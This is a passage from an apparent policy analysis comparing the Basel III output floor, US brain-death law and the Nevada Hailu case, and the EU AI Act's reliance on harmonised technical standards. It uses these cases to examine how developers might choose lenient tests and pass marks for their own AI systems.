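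### The floor in 2026

The Basel Committee scheduled the floor to rise in steps from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. Canada started early and has kept some kind of floor since it first allowed internal models in 2008, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's bank regulator. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have each taken a different approach.

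EU law includes the floor, set at 72.5% according to *Basel III*, a guide from the securities-lending trade association ISLA. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that all the new Basel rules except those for trading have applied since January 2025, though the floor is still being phased in. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in banks' risk-weighted assets at 8% once the floor applies in full, by 2033.

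The EU's output floor may never apply in full. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that France's bank supervisor wants to change the floor permanently, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the transitional relief permanent would cut capital requirements the most of the options under discussion in November. The European Commission plans to propose legislation on bank capital in early 2027. Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness* lists loans to companies without a credit rating among the likely subjects.

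The UK chose the same formula, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Output floor* sets out as near-final policy. In January 2025 the Authority postponed the start of its new Basel rules to January 2027.

In the US, federal agencies proposed new capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's blog. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, describes the American position as a rejection of the output floor that leaves the EU with difficult decisions. A floor that one country adopts alone is hard to keep. European banks compete with American ones, and the Commission has already softened its trading rules for three years because other countries were late with theirs.

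### The case for internal models

Defenders of internal models point out that regulators allowed them because fixed weights treat very different borrowers alike and so reward banks for choosing the riskier ones. The output floor brings back some of this problem. In the example with a model result of 50 and a floor of 72.5, the bank could replace safe loans with riskier ones in the same official category, and its requirement would not rise until the model result passed 72.5.

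The German data partly support the defenders. The approved models underestimated risk overall, but they were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. A model can rank borrowers well while understating the risk of all of them, so a regulator that discards it also loses a useful ranking.

Supervisors have also become stricter. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that included more than 200 on-site examinations. According to Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, a senior official at the French supervisor argues that this review and the repairs that followed have already dealt with the unjustified differences between banks' results. The German data end in 2012, so they cannot show whether the official is right. Comparing predicted and actual defaults again, using recent loans, could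 test the claim.

Behn and colleagues doubt that closer supervision is enough, because supervisors were already approving the models when the errors arose, and banks will adapt to whatever measure determines how much capital they must hold. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of total assets without risk weights. A bank cannot lower that requirement with an optimistic model, but the rule treats safe and risky loans the same, so it works best as a second limit alongside risk weights.

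### What a floor needs

The output floor works because the bank's model and the fixed formula cover the same loans and produce results in the same unit. AI developers' own tests often measure different things, so a similar floor would first require a reference test that every developer must run, scored on the same scale as the developer's own test.

Suppose both tests measure the share of comparable hacking problems that a model solves, and the law requires a score below 10%. The developer's test gives 5% and the reference test gives 20%. With a floor at 72.5% of the reference result, the developer would have to report at least 14.5%, and the model would fail. The reference test could be fairly crude, as the fixed weights are, but its score would have to rise with the danger. If it stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens and therefore gave only 6%, the floor would drop to 4.35%, and the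 model would pass with the developer's score of 5%.

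## Brain death: a legal definition and the tests doctors use

American law sets a demanding requirement for brain death but lets doctors choose the tests. A mistaken finding would seldom come to light, because doctors normally switch off the ventilator afterwards. In banking, by contrast, later defaults showed how inaccurate the banks' own models had been.

The law needs a definition of brain death because a ventilator can keep oxygen reaching the heart of a patient whose brain has stopped working. The heart then goes on beating, so doctors can no longer rely on the older sign of death, a stopped heart, to tell whether the patient is dead.

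In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the Act, a person is dead once circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The brain stem, at the base of the brain, controls breathing and many reflexes. Pope writes in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 American jurisdictions have adopted the Act and the other 16 have similar rules.

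The Act requires that "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly ceased. Doctors must determine this by "accepted medical standards", but the Act does not name a document or an organization that sets them. The drafters rejected "reasonable medical standards", the phrase in an earlier model law, because it was unclear whose idea of reasonable counted. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) points out that "accepted" has the same problem, since the Act does not specify who must accept the standards.

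### The bedside tests

The best-known guidelines come from the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), a professional association, which first published them in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023. Doctors who follow them must establish that the patient is in a coma, has no brain stem reflexes and cannot breathe unaided.

Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists the current steps. Doctors must first know what injured the brain and rule out conditions that can mimic brain death, such as sedative drugs, low blood pressure or a body temperature below 36°C. They then check that the patient does not respond to pain, blink when the eye is touched, gag or cough, and that the pupils do not react to bright light.

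The apnea test comes last. Doctors supply oxygen but stop the ventilator's breaths, usually for eight to ten minutes, while carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. A working brain stem would make the patient try to breathe. To meet the criteria for brain death, the patient must not breathe, the carbon dioxide pressure must reach at least 60 mm Hg and rise at least 20 mm Hg above its starting level, and the blood's pH must fall below 7.30. If the patient takes even one breath, the criteria are not met and doctors must stop the test.

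Adults need one examination, while children need two, by different clinicians and at least 12 hours apart. Doctors add another test, such as a scan of blood flow to the brain, only if they cannot complete or interpret the usual ones. The 2023 guideline advises against using an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, even in those cases.

### What the tests can miss

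These tests examine only part of what the Act covers. *What Should We Do About the Mismatch Between Legal Criteria for Death* (Robbins and Bernat, 2020) explains that doctors at the bedside can observe breathing and movements, which depend on the brain stem. In principle, a patient whose outgoing nerve pathways no longer worked could be conscious and still appear brain-dead.

Hormone release is a more common example. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, controls the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Some patients whose bedside tests all indicate brain death still release it. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) cites estimates that between 9% and 90% of patients declared brain-dead keep some function in the hypothalamus. These estimates vary too widely to show how common the problem is, but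 even the lowest is about one patient in eleven.

The word "irreversible" causes a separate difficulty because brain tissue that is short of blood stops working before it dies, and a bedside examination cannot show whether it might recover. Robbins and Bernat suggest repeating the examination after a delay, but nobody knows how long the delay must be.

The American Academy of Neurology (AAN) defended its guidelines in a 2019 position statement, *Brain death, the determination of brain death, and member guidance* (Russell, Epstein and colleagues). The AAN knew of no patient who had recovered any brain function after doctors applied the guidelines correctly. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors nearly always withdraw support after declaring brain death, which leaves the patient no chance to recover. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that the AAN acknowledged two mistaken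 diagnoses in 2023.

The family of Jahi McMath, a girl from California, took the rare step of keeping her on a ventilator even though independent doctors had found her brain-dead by the accepted tests. Robbins and Bernat recount reports that she later went through puberty, which depends on hormones that the brain controls, and that a scan nine months after her injury showed some preserved brain tissue. Other specialists dispute what her case proves.

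### The Hailu case

The Nevada Supreme Court considered the mismatch in *Guardianship of the Person and Estate of Aden Hailu* (2015). Hailu, a 20-year-old student, went to hospital with abdominal pain on April 1, 2015. Her brain lost oxygen during exploratory surgery, and she never woke up. Over the next two weeks, the hospital ran three EEGs, and all showed brain activity.

On April 13 the hospital's head of neurology found that she was not brain-dead. She was chewing on the ventilator tube, and she moved her arms when he stimulated them. By the next day she no longer did either. On May 28 doctors took her off the ventilator for ten minutes. She did not breathe, and the hospital concluded, without running a fourth EEG, that this confirmed brain death "unequivocally".

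Her father, Fanuel Gebreyes, asked a court to stop the hospital from disconnecting her. A doctor who testified for him conceded that she would be considered brain-dead if the AAN guidelines were strictly applied. The trial judge ruled for the hospital because its doctors had followed those guidelines.

In November the Nevada Supreme Court reversed that decision. The trial judge had considered whether the doctors satisfied the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines satisfied the statute. The justices found that the evidence left two questions unanswered:

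- Do the states that enacted the Uniform Determination of Death Act regard the AAN guidelines as accepted medical standards?
- Do the guidelines adequately measure whether all functions of the entire brain have ceased?

The hospital had cited only a report from New Jersey to show that the guidelines were accepted, but New Jersey had decided against adopting them. The court found that when states began passing the Act, the accepted method was a set of criteria that a Harvard Medical School committee had published in 1968. Like the guidelines, the Harvard criteria require coma, no breathing and no reflexes, but they add a flat EEG as confirmation and a repeat of all the tests at least 24 hours later.

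The court also cited a survey as showing that 84% of brain death determinations still included an EEG. That figure probably overstates how often doctors relied on one, because the survey examined hospitals' written protocols, and a protocol can list a test for difficult cases without requiring it for every patient.

The court said that judges defer to doctors on the criteria for measuring brain function, but that "it is the duty of the law to establish the applicable standard" those criteria must meet. The court's "standard" is what earlier sections called the legal requirement, and its "criteria" include both the measurable signs and the tests for them. Doctors may therefore choose the test, but a judge can still ask whether it measures what the statute requires.

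The court did not want to hold doctors to the medicine of 1968 either. It quoted a Connecticut decision, *State v. Guess* (1998), whose judges were "loath to limit the criteria to a fixed point in the past". For that reason it declined to order an EEG or any other particular test. But it was troubled that the hospital had run three EEGs in April and none after the apnea test. The hospital's lawyer answered "I don't know" when the justices asked why it had run the EEGs if they were unnecessary.

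The court did not decide whether Hailu was alive. It kept her on life support for the time being and sent the case back so that experts could testify on both questions.

### Nevada puts the guidelines into law

The Nevada Legislature responded with *Assembly Bill No. 424* (2017), which requires doctors to determine brain death under the AAN's 2010 guideline for adults or a 2012 guideline for children. The law also covers "any subsequent revisions" that the medical organizations approve, so the AAN can change Nevada's test for adults without a new vote by the legislature. The bill removed a clause about keeping the law uniform among states, on which the court had relied, and clarified that doctors do not need the family's consent to determine brain death.

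This settled which guidelines count as accepted in Nevada. But the legislature kept the requirement that "all functions of the person's entire brain" have ceased, and did not declare that a patient who meets the tests' criteria satisfies it. A family could still argue that this is a separate requirement and that the tests do not measure it. A hospital could reply that legislators knew about the problem when they chose the guidelines, and must have considered them sufficient.

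The 2023 revision makes the conflict harder to avoid by allowing doctors to declare brain death "despite evidence of neuroendocrine function", meaning the brain's control of hormones. If Nevada's law has adopted that revision, as its wording suggests, a doctor there can follow the required guideline and declare a patient dead while one function of the brain continues.

Russell and colleagues explain that the AAN supports similar laws elsewhere because they remove doubt about which tests count and leave the content to the medical profession. In 2019, Nevada was still the only state whose law named the guidelines. Medical associations can also adopt them without legislation. Indiana's state medical association (ISMA) has replaced its outdated policies with the 2023 guideline, according to its *New definition of brain death adopted*. Such a policy may help a court decide what doctors accept,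 but it cannot change the statutory definition of death.

### Differences between hospitals

Where the law names no guideline, each hospital writes its own policy. In *Variability of Brain Death Policies in the United States*, Greer, Wang and colleagues (2015) collected policies from hospitals in all 50 states and compared 492 of them with the AAN's 2010 guideline.

| Subject | 2010 AAN guideline | Hospital policies |
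|---|---|---|
| Examinations of an adult | One is enough | 13% required one, 66% two and 21% three to five |
| Apnea test | Required | 97% required it |
| Low blood pressure | Doctors must rule it out | 56% required this |
| Cough reflex | Must be absent | 79% required this |
| Additional test, such as an EEG or scan | Only if the usual tests are inadequate | 6.5% required one for every patient |

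Some hospitals therefore left out safeguards, while others required more than the guideline did. About 87% of policies required at least one extra examination. Only a third required expertise in neurology or neurosurgery, and 150 did not specify who could determine brain death. A quarter still mentioned evoked potentials, a test of the brain's electrical responses that had fallen out of favor.

A written policy does not prove which steps doctors perform or skip. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe a survey of doctors at academic medical centers in which only 25% reported following the AAN guidelines. About 10% had not completed an apnea test. More worrying, 28% reported ordering another test to confirm death after a patient had breathed during the apnea test, although a breath means that the patient is alive.

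More recent evidence suggests that the variation persists. *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in practice as widely reported.

Practice also differs abroad. *Brain death and postmortem organ donation*, a survey of centers in a European study of brain injury, found that 64% required an additional test. Israel put its tests into law and made additional tests compulsory. *Challenges in Organ Transplantation* reports that this made hospitals more consistent, but doctors could not complete the required tests on some patients. Several of these patients had signed donor cards but died without being able to donate.

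### Objections and consent

New Jersey is the only state with a religious exemption. If a finding of brain death would conflict with a patient's religious beliefs, doctors there must wait until circulation and breathing stop to declare death. The same patient could be legally dead in another state but alive in New Jersey, and McMath's family moved her there from California. California and New York require hospitals to give objecting families some time, but the patient remains legally dead.

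Unlike substitution by a developer, this exemption replaces the usual test with one that is harder to pass. It also protects the person who would suffer from a mistake. Supporters argue that it respects beliefs in several religions and avoids lawsuits, while the AAN wants every state to determine death the same way.

Families elsewhere have tried to prevent the tests altogether. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that courts in Virginia and Nevada held that doctors needed no consent, whereas courts in Montana and Kansas required it for the apnea test. Supporters of a consent requirement argue that the apnea test can harm a badly injured patient who is still alive. Opponents reply that a family could then keep doctors from finding out whether the patient is dead.

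The dispute has continued in Texas. In June, Ma (2026) reported in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* that the family of a two-year-old girl, with the support of state leaders, was suing Texas Children's Hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death.

### The attempt to rewrite the Act

The Uniform Law Commission tried to align the legal definition with the tests. One option in a 2023 draft would have replaced the loss of "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brain stem reflexes. These are almost exactly what doctors check at the bedside, so a working hypothalamus would no longer prevent a declaration of death.

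Critics saw this as a weaker legal requirement. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops' conference argued that it would replace whole-brain death with "partial brain death" (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). The Commission could not reach agreement. In January 2024 the drafting committee's leaders described the work as paused (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024, *By Statute or by Common Law?*), and Heartland Daily News quoted an email from them saying they would schedule no more meetings. The pause was still in effect when Fitzsimmons and colleagues published their paper in May 2025.

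Many doctors had wanted the change. Ariane Lewis, a neurologist who helped write the 2023 guideline, examined the positions of 41 organizations. According to NYU Langone, where she works, most medical organizations favored bringing the legal definition into line with medical practice.

The American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and its partners published their new guideline in October 2023, shortly after the pause. The AAN's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023) explains that the experts relied on a formal consensus process because they lacked high-quality evidence. Doctors now have a more detailed procedure, but the statute has not changed.

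### An easier test or an overly broad law

Fitzsimmons and colleagues accuse the AAN of replacing the legal definition with its own. They argue that the statute requires the loss of all functions and that a professional association cannot create an exception for hormones. They also object that the 2023 guideline uses "permanent" instead of "irreversible". A loss can be permanent because doctors have decided not to try to reverse it, even if reversing it might have been possible.

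They would keep the legal requirement and improve the tests, for example by checking the hypothalamus. This might not need new technology. A patient who stops releasing vasopressin usually develops diabetes insipidus, which means passing large amounts of dilute urine, so the absence of this condition can be a sign that the hypothalamus still works.

Russell and colleagues read the statute differently. They compare brain death with the death of the heart, which doctors can declare without proving that every heart cell has died. In their view, some continuing hormone release is compatible with the loss of whole-brain function. Robbins and Bernat also prefer to read the Act as referring to the brain as a whole, but concede that nobody has identified exactly which functions this includes. Leaving the list open gives doctors considerable freedom to fit the requirement to their tests.

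Doctors have a good historical defense for not testing hormones. Pope explains that the words "entire brain" distinguish brain death from a persistent vegetative state, in which patients lose higher functions but keep a working brain stem. Making that distinction did not require a hormone test. The Harvard criteria did not include a hormone test either, so doctors did not drop one after the Act passed.

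The EEG looks more like a substitution, because it was part of the Harvard criteria and the AAN later stopped requiring it. But the Harvard report recommended an EEG only "when available", and the committee's chair later said its members had not felt strongly about it. An EEG can also give misleading results, so dropping it did not necessarily make the diagnosis less accurate.

At least one legislator may have meant the law literally. At a 1979 hearing on Nevada's first brain death law, a senator said that disconnecting a patient with a heartbeat and a brainwave would be murder. That senator might not have expected that doctors could later declare death without checking for brainwaves.

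### Doctors and AI developers

The tests for brain death show how a profession can come to treat its own procedure as the legal requirement. The trial judge in *Hailu* accepted compliance with the guidelines as compliance with the statute. David Greer, who led work on the 2023 guideline, defined brain death in the AAN's announcement as a state in which "clinicians cannot observe or elicit any clinical signs of brain function". This definition includes the result of an examination. An AI developer would do something similar if it defined "substantial help with serious cyberattacks" as solving more than 10% of its own 80 hacking problems.

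But doctors have much less to gain from an easy test. A developer whose model passes can sell it, while a doctor usually gains nothing from declaring a patient dead. Hospitals may want to free an intensive-care bed or obtain organs for transplant, and the 2023 guideline addresses the second motive by barring transplant surgeons from the evaluation. Most hospital policies required more examinations than the guideline did, which is consistent with weaker incentives to make the test easy. The German banks' errors, by contrast, reduced the capital they had to hold.

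Doctors also work from shared, published guidelines, while each AI developer writes its own framework. A family can watch the examination and ask another doctor to repeat it, but an outsider usually needs a developer's cooperation to repeat tests on an unreleased model.

The greatest legal difference is that Hailu's father could go to court before the hospital disconnected the ventilator, and the judges could compare the guidelines with the words "all functions". California's SB 53 gives the public no such right to sue and contains no safety requirement that a judge could compare a developer's test against.

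## The EU AI Act: legal requirements filled in by technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains safety requirements that a judge or regulator could check a developer's test against. It uses the same method as EU law on lifts, toys and medical devices. The Act lists the requirements a high-risk system must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into use, and private standards bodies write technical standards that explain how to meet them. The Act does not specify the test or the pass mark, so developers' freedom to choose their tests depends largely on what the technical standards add.

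### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The Act places most duties on a system's "provider", usually the developer. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk system. One is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under other EU law. The other serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or border control, unless it is exempt because it poses no significant risk.

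Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it.

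Article 9 also contains the main rule on testing. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Metrics here are criteria, and thresholds are pass marks.

Because the Act requires thresholds to be "prior defined", a provider whose system misses its threshold cannot relax the threshold and count the same result as a pass. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports, so an authority can check whether the threshold came before the result. The American state laws have no such rule.

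The word "appropriate" constrains the choice of tests much less. In a hypothetical example, a system marks essays for university entrance. Its provider measures how often the system's mark differs from an experienced examiner's by more than one grade, and sets a limit of 10%. The test uses 1,000 essays, 900 by native speakers and 100 by other applicants. The error rate is 4% for native speakers (36 essays) and 30% for the others (30 essays). The overall error rate is 6.6%, so the system passes. It would have failed if the provider had applied the 10% limit to each group separately.

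A regulator could argue that an overall average is not appropriate for a university entrance exam. Other articles would support that argument, because they require the provider to examine its data for bias and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, including its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". But the Act does not require the system to pass for every group, and it does not specify whether 10% is a reasonable limit.

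### How a technical standard gains legal force

EU product law has left such details to technical standards since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission formally requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they cannot vote and do not help with the drafting.

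The Commission then reviews the finished document and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The document becomes a "harmonised standard" under EU law, and a system that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. The Commission clarified in its 2025 request to the two bodies that this presumption extends only to the requirements that the document covers.

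Providers may ignore a technical standard and prove compliance in their own way, but they must then make the whole case themselves. If a provider has followed a cited standard, a regulator that doubts the system must show why the system falls short. A cited standard with an easy test would therefore let providers use that test in place of a harder one and give them a legal advantage for doing so.

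The Commission's review is the main protection against this. Reviewers use a checklist to assess whether a document is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and suitable for proving compliance objectively. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied these criteria to all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

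The Commission has also rejected an existing international technical standard for managing AI within an organization, ISO/IEC 42001, which companies could have used to meet the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's. After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

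If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. These could in principle name a test and a pass mark. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished technical standards were deficient.

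### When a provider may assess its own system

The Act requires a conformity assessment before release. In some cases, a "notified body" (an outside organization that a member state has authorized) must carry it out.

| High-risk system | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as recruitment or exam marking | The provider |
| Biometric systems that follow cited technical standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
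| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

The provider of the essay-marking system would therefore define the metric, set the limit, run the test and declare that the system complies. No outsider has to look at the test before the system marks students' essays, though an authority could investigate later and order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market.

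Following technical standards has a second advantage for providers of biometric systems, because it lets them avoid an outside assessor. Some product laws also let manufacturers do this, but the AI Act allows it only if they have also applied technical standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, having this option does not take a product out of the high-risk class, contrary to what some companies had hoped.

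The content of the technical standards therefore affects both how a system is tested and how easily its provider can avoid outside assessment. A provider has to meet strict requirements to qualify for self-assessment if the standards are demanding. But if they leave the choice of test to the provider, it can follow them to avoid outside assessment and still choose how to pass.

### What the first technical standards fix

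CEN and CENELEC finished the first technical standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, also reports the citation and says that providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17.

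Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. The provider must decide which tests to run and how often, and must record those decisions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the new standard for quality management. A provider that follows the standard gains no presumption that its AI system is accurate or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

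The document also appears to leave the choice of test to the provider. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), was meant for a broad range of AI systems and for providers of any size. Its material on verification and validation, the part closest to testing, was about one page long. That leaves little room for particular tests or pass marks, since the same page has to cover exam marking, border control and medical devices.

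A separate draft standard, prEN 18228, covers risk management and went out for public comment in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft has a chapter on testing that covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. It defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test's objectives and of "the means and schedule for achieving them". This suggests that each provider chooses its own means and records them. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system.

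The provider of the essay-marking system could probably follow this process and keep its overall limit of 10%. It would write a policy for acceptable risk, set the limit, plan the test, run it and file the report. The draft might make the limit harder to defend, because it covers risks to fundamental rights and includes an annex on setting criteria for them. But the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

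The draft gives providers further freedom in how they test by defining the "state of the art" as what experts generally accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the latest research. A provider could have used this definition to defend a small token budget in cyber testing until experts generally accepted AISI's results.

CEN and CENELEC have a precedent for leaving the level of acceptable risk open. Their draft draws on ISO 14971, the technical standard for risk management in medical devices, which also leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria. But more specialized medical device standards set many of the numerical limits, such as how much electric current may leak from a device into a patient. AI has few such standards so far. A draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, is further along than most. A standard for one kind of system has more scope to name specific tests than a standard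 for all AI systems.

In this draft, the standards bodies have declined to decide how much risk society should accept. The Certification Working Group thought these bodies lacked the legitimacy to make that choice. The legislature did not set a level either, so the provider decides, even though it profits if the system passes.

### Late technical standards and the 2026 delay

The Commission first requested technical standards for AI in 2023, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Official Journal had not cited any technical standards for the Act when the EU postponed those duties in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

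The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, 12 months later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

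The Commission had proposed that the rules start once technical standards were available, and no later than the same two dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislature chose fixed dates instead and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Even so, the delay has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers have thus gained more than a year to release systems that may never have to pass the Act's tests.

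The remaining documents may not be ready. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still open for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality were not expected to reach that stage until September. All these drafts still have to get through comments, a vote and the Commission's review.

If a technical standard is missing in December 2027, the legal requirement will still apply. Providers will have to decide for themselves which threshold is "appropriate", without a presumption of conformity, and authorities and courts will judge their choices later. In Kaplow's terms, this would be an open standard. Careful providers might test more than they need to, while others might take the risk that nobody will check.

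In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of standard-setting that aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Four years is still very long for AI. A committee that began work in 2022 by choosing particular tests for language models would have chosen them before ChatGPT existed. This is a good reason for technical standards to avoid naming tests, but it does not explain why they should avoid setting an acceptable level of risk, which changes much more slowly.

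### A lighter route for general-purpose models

Frontier models fall under another part of the Act, which covers "general-purpose" models, those that can be used for many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers must also evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The Act does not list these protocols. These requirements are not a form of certification, because a provider needs no conformity assessment before release.

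The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a technical standard exists, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

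Like the American state laws, the Code relies on a framework that the provider writes. For each systemic risk, the provider must define its own criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, normally as tiers based on what the model can do. The company from the earlier example could still choose its own criterion and limit.

But the Code restricts the provider in ways the state laws do not. The tiers must be measurable, so an undefined limit such as "severe" harm would not be enough. The provider must also allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria, so a failed test has consequences even if the provider never promised to pause.

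The Code also covers the effort put into a test, requiring evaluators to try to draw out as much of a model's ability as realistic attackers could. It does not specify a number of tokens, but many criminals could afford attempts of 50 million tokens, so a provider that stopped at 2 million would have trouble arguing that it had met this requirement.

Official guidance on the Code has so far covered responsibilities within the company in more detail than levels of risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also provides a detailed checklist for doing so. Better assurance would address the lack of internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks. But an internal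 auditor who checks the company against its own criteria may have no reason to object if those criteria are lenient.

The outcome depends a good deal on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. It can evaluate a model itself and ask for changes. If it rejected a company's criteria as too weak, other companies would learn what "acceptable" means in practice. California's attorney general has no comparable way to challenge the level of risk a company has chosen.

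### The dispute over standards bodies

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI technical standards were being made. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for, and that documents with legal force should meet the same transparency requirements as other law.

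The complaint drew on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In an earlier reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) had written of CEN and CENELEC that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the judgment. The Commission answered that it must monitor the work closely and review the result, but may not interfere with the technical content as long as the document matches the law.

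Nobody can easily verify who writes the documents. Even Commission officials can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. In a 2025 committee survey, more than half of the experts were from civil society organizations, public authorities or academia, or were classed as "independents". This may not refute the complaint, because the independents may include consultants with corporate clients. The group wanted such consultants to name their clients. A head count also doesn't measure how much drafting each expert does, and a large company can pay its staff to attend every meeting.

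The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes expertise that companies have, and that companies must use the result. It points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The EU also gives average yearly grants of about €1.4 million to a consumer organization and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation for their work on standards of all kinds. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

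Small firms may want cheap tests as much as large ones do, so their leadership does not rule out company influence over the pass mark. Even a perfectly balanced committee would not remove that influence if its documents let every provider set its own pass mark. Under prEN 18228 as drafted, each company decides internally what risk is acceptable, and consumer groups and trade unions have no say in that decision.

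Standards bodies normally sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read the rules that protect them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the public interest requires the disclosure of harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the Court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission says the public interest does not require their disclosure, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it and because publishing the drafting papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Outsiders can comment on drafts during a public consultation.

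The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman finds no maladministration and accepts that the Commission's review of the documents is meaningful, but urges the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's October proposal would partly achieve this by making standards developed under EU law free to read and requiring standards bodies to involve civil society, academics and public authorities. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

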